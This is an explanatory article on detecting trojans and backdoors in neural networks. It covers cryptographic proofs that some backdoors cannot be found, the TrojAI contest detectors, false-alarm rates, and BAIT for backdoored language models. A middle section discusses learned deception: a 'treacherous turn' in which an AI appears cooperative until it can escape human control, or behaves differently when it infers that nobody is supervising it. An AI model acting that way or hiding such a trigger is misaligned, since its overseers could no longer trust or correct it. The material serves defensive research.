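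Their first theorem applies to any classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on the same assumption. If it holds, a defender who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has no practical way to find even one input on which the backdoored network differs from the original. Seeing the parameters would not make this search feasible, so trigger inversion would also fail. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who examines the network itself, so weight analysis might still reveal it.

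Under the second theorem, even a defender with the complete network and its training data can do no better than guess. But the theorem covers only a simple design, with one hidden layer of fixed random weights and a trained output layer. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same assumption for codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for another single-layer design, the random ReLU network, assuming that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint signal in random data, is hard.

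Neither theorem conflicts with the competition's results. Exness and IUB read the networks' weights, and the first theorem doesn't cover detectors that do this. The second theorem doesn't apply to those networks because training had adjusted all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept because developers normally start from random weights and then train them further. They showed that the first kind of backdoor can survive further training, but left open whether the second kind can.

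Cryptography is less useful to an attacker who can only add mislabeled examples to the training data, as in *BadNets*. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker cannot plant a rule for which inputs count as triggers that is impractical for the defender to reconstruct. If training on the attacker's labeled examples teaches the network the rule, a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn it by the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. But someone who has just downloaded a network has no examples of triggered inputs, and reconstructing a rule is a different task from noticing that one exists. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who can write the rule directly into the weights.

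Where no proof applies, attackers can still adapt to the detectors they expect. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on the TrojAI program, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider both trigger inversion and weight analysis vulnerable to this. TrojAI was run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and held a long series of detection contests, called rounds, on tasks from image classification to language.

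### Something to compare the network with

Many of the successful detectors learn from example networks with known labels. Huster and colleagues developed one of the simplest, linear weight classification. It measures how well each parameter alone separates the clean networks from the trojaned ones, and keeps the 1,000 parameters whose AUROC is furthest from 50%. A logistic regression then combines these parameters into a score.

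Networks that start from different random weights may have their neurons in different orders, so Huster and colleagues sort the numbers in each layer from lowest to highest. A layer with the weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 becomes −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, whatever order its neurons are in. The first measurement is always the layer's lowest weight, the second is the next lowest, and so on. Sorting raised the AUROC from 54% to 87% on the competition's MNIST networks and from 44% to 90% on its traffic-sign networks.

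Developers often fine-tune a public network, or train it further for their own task. The method can then subtract the public network's weights first, leaving only what fine-tuning changed. It scored between 89% and 100% in five of six TrojAI rounds. In three of those five, both the clean and the trojaned networks had been fine-tuned, so the detector can't have succeeded merely by recognizing extra training, as it might have in the 2022 competition.

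The detector scored 52% in the sixth round, where the test networks differed from the examples in both their data and their triggers. A new trigger alone does not necessarily cause such a failure. In a small experiment with pictures of clothing, the detector scored between 83% and 100% on one type of trigger after learning from another. It still needs example networks that represent the ones under test, generally about 50 of them.

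A developer who keeps updating a network can also compare each new version with the previous one. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents MIST, a detector for developers who trust the old version and its training data, but not all of the new fine-tuning data.

MIST first measures how a normal update changes a network. It splits the trusted data in half, trains a network on one half, and fine-tunes it on the other. For each label, it makes one histogram of the values in a late layer before fine-tuning and one after, then computes the distance between the two. Repeating this with 15 splits gives the typical distance for each label and how much the distances vary. MIST then computes the same distances for the real update and raises an alarm if, taken together, they fall outside the range that should contain 99.9% of clean updates.

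Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on eight kinds of trojan in small image classifiers. It classified 95% of the updates correctly, compared with 75% for the best of three other detectors, including Neural Cleanse and ABS. Unlike MIST, the other detectors had no earlier version of the network for comparison, so the gap reflects the value of that reference as well as the method. After one more clean update, MIST's accuracy fell to 89%, mainly because of false alarms on one or two of the ten clean networks for each dataset. The eight attacks differ mostly in the form of their triggers, so the result provides little evidence about trojans designed to keep a network's internal activity normal.

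Someone with a single downloaded network may have no other networks to compare it with. They could train example networks, as MNTD does, but only if the network is small enough to train many times. Otherwise, the detector has to compare parts of the one network with each other. Neural Cleanse does this by searching for a label with an unusually small trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a faster check, which adds up the weights leading to each label in the final layer. A trojaned network has to assign the target label to a much wider range of inputs than the other labels, so that label's total tends to be unusually large. But the totals also vary naturally between architectures and datasets, so this check, too, works better with a set of known networks for choosing a threshold.

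### Larger models

A trojan is probably easier to hide in a network with spare capacity. If a task needs nearly all of a network's capacity, a trojan has to disturb weights that the task depends on. In a larger network, many tiny changes can add up to the same effect. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. They advise caution about the cause, because a larger model also gives the detector more measurements to sort through, so the detector needs more examples to learn from.

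Their report gives scores for both weight analysis and trigger inversion in five of the later rounds:

| TrojAI round | Weight analysis (AUROC) | Trigger inversion (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 75% | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 99% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 95% | 100% |
| Malware detection, second round | 99% | 99% |
| Malware detection, third round | 72% | 71% |

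Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, especially as models became larger. But in these five rounds, it led by a wide margin only in object detection, where the network must find and label several things in one picture. Both approaches did badly in the third malware round, so something other than the weakness of weight analysis made those trojans hard to find.

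Trigger inversion is also slow. Scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS needed an average of 50 hours to check one object-detection network, but the contest allowed only ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner designed for this task, finished in a few hundred seconds by narrowing the search to the most promising objects and regions. Weight analysis is much faster once the detector is trained, but it produces only a score, whereas trigger inversion can produce a trigger the user can test.

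### Detectors outside the contest

TrojAI's evaluators took three of the contest's image classification rounds, from 2020 and 2021, and ran each round's detectors on networks from the other two. Several detectors that did well in their own round did poorly on networks from the others, although one team's entries transferred better with each successive round. In the last of the three rounds, some of that team's early entries did very well on the training networks but poorly on new ones. Its next entry did worse on the training networks but better on new ones, which suggests that the earlier entries had partly memorized their training examples.

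Clean networks can also learn shortcuts that work much like triggers, such as the antlers that ABS found for the label "deer". Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean networks were wrongly flagged as trojaned by the detectors of at least half the teams compared.

The evaluators did not establish that natural trojans caused these mistakes. They searched street-sign classifiers for small patches that act like triggers, and found some in clean networks. But none of the patches that matched the form of the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. The misjudged networks had more often received strong adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately altered inputs to make it more robust, but this was not true in every round.

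False alarms matter more when trojans are rare. Suppose a model-sharing site hosts 10,000 models, 10 of which contain trojans, and its detector catches 95% of trojans but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It will flag 9 or 10 trojaned models and about 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts will be correct. In a contest where half of the networks contain trojans, 95% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

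Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis, which takes little compute, then using trigger inversion to check the suspicious ones. If the second detector also had a false-alarm rate of 5%, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, only about 25 of the 500 false alerts would remain. However, the clean networks that half of the TrojAI teams mistook for trojaned ones suggest that different detectors often make the same mistakes.

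### Planted trojans and learned deception

The organizers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge were also interested in hidden behavior that nobody had planted. On the competition website, they called trojans "the closest modern analogue" to a treacherous turn, in which an AI system appears cooperative until it has enough power to escape human control. They argued that a future system might deceive people without malice, because deception helped it achieve a goal or win approval.

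In both cases, a model passes ordinary tests and then abruptly changes its behavior in conditions the testers did not reproduce. Researchers can also practice detection on trojans. Because they planted the behavior themselves, they know which networks contain it and can measure how often a detector is right.

But the two arise differently. An attacker adds a trojan to a network that would otherwise lack it, and Reese and colleagues note that such deliberate changes leave clues. If a model learned to deceive during ordinary training, other models trained the same way might have learned it too. Linear weight classification would then have no clean examples to learn from, and MIST might have no trustworthy earlier version. The trigger could also be much harder to search for than a patch in the corner of an image. A model might change its behavior when it infers that nobody is supervising it,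 which could depend on an entire situation.

Success at finding planted trojans is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would find learned deception. Failure would be more worrying, because a detector that misses planted behavior despite having hundreds of labeled examples is unlikely to do better with none. But a model that reasons about its supervisors may need much more internal machinery than a digit classifier needs to recognize a patch, which could give a detector more to find.

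### Backdoors in language models

Language models are a closer test of this concern than digit classifiers, because their hidden behavior can be an entire reply or a way of responding. The Trojan Detection Challenge moved to language models in 2023, giving contestants the target texts of planted trojans and asking them to find the triggers. BAIT, a detector that Reese and colleagues describe, instead looks for the target text without knowing the trigger.

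A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training a model to produce a fixed text in response to a trigger also teaches it to follow each token of that text with the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text regardless of the prompt. One of the test models had the target text "Michael! He is the best!" If BAIT adds "Michael" after an unrelated question, a clean model could continue in many ways, but the backdoored model is likely to complete the slogan.

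BAIT achieved an average AUROC of 98% on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors, compared with 61% for earlier search methods adapted to the task. It also scored 100% in TrojAI's language-model round and, without any adjustment, on a revised version of that round. Many of these models had seven or eight billion parameters, far more than the image classifiers in the 2022 competition, so a trojan in a large model is not necessarily hard to find.

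However, BAIT depends on the backdoor producing a fixed text. Reese and colleagues also examined models with a backdoor that makes replies condescending when a certain word appears in the prompt. Those replies may have no wording in common for BAIT to recover. A trigger could also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, which leaves far too many possibilities to search. Reese and colleagues therefore regard backdoor detection in language models as unsolved, despite BAIT's perfect score.

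Kaneko compared how well an attacker could plant a secret trigger rule with how well a defender who already had some examples of the trigger could reconstruct it. The experiments used four language models with between seven and nine billion parameters. Both attacker and defender succeeded more often with more examples when the rule was learnable, but stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn. The defender needed about as many examples as the attacker if the labels were accurate. Labels from an existing trigger-inversion method increased the number needed, and the difference grew as the rule became more complex. The main obstacle for a defender who starts with only the model is therefore finding the first examples of the trigger.
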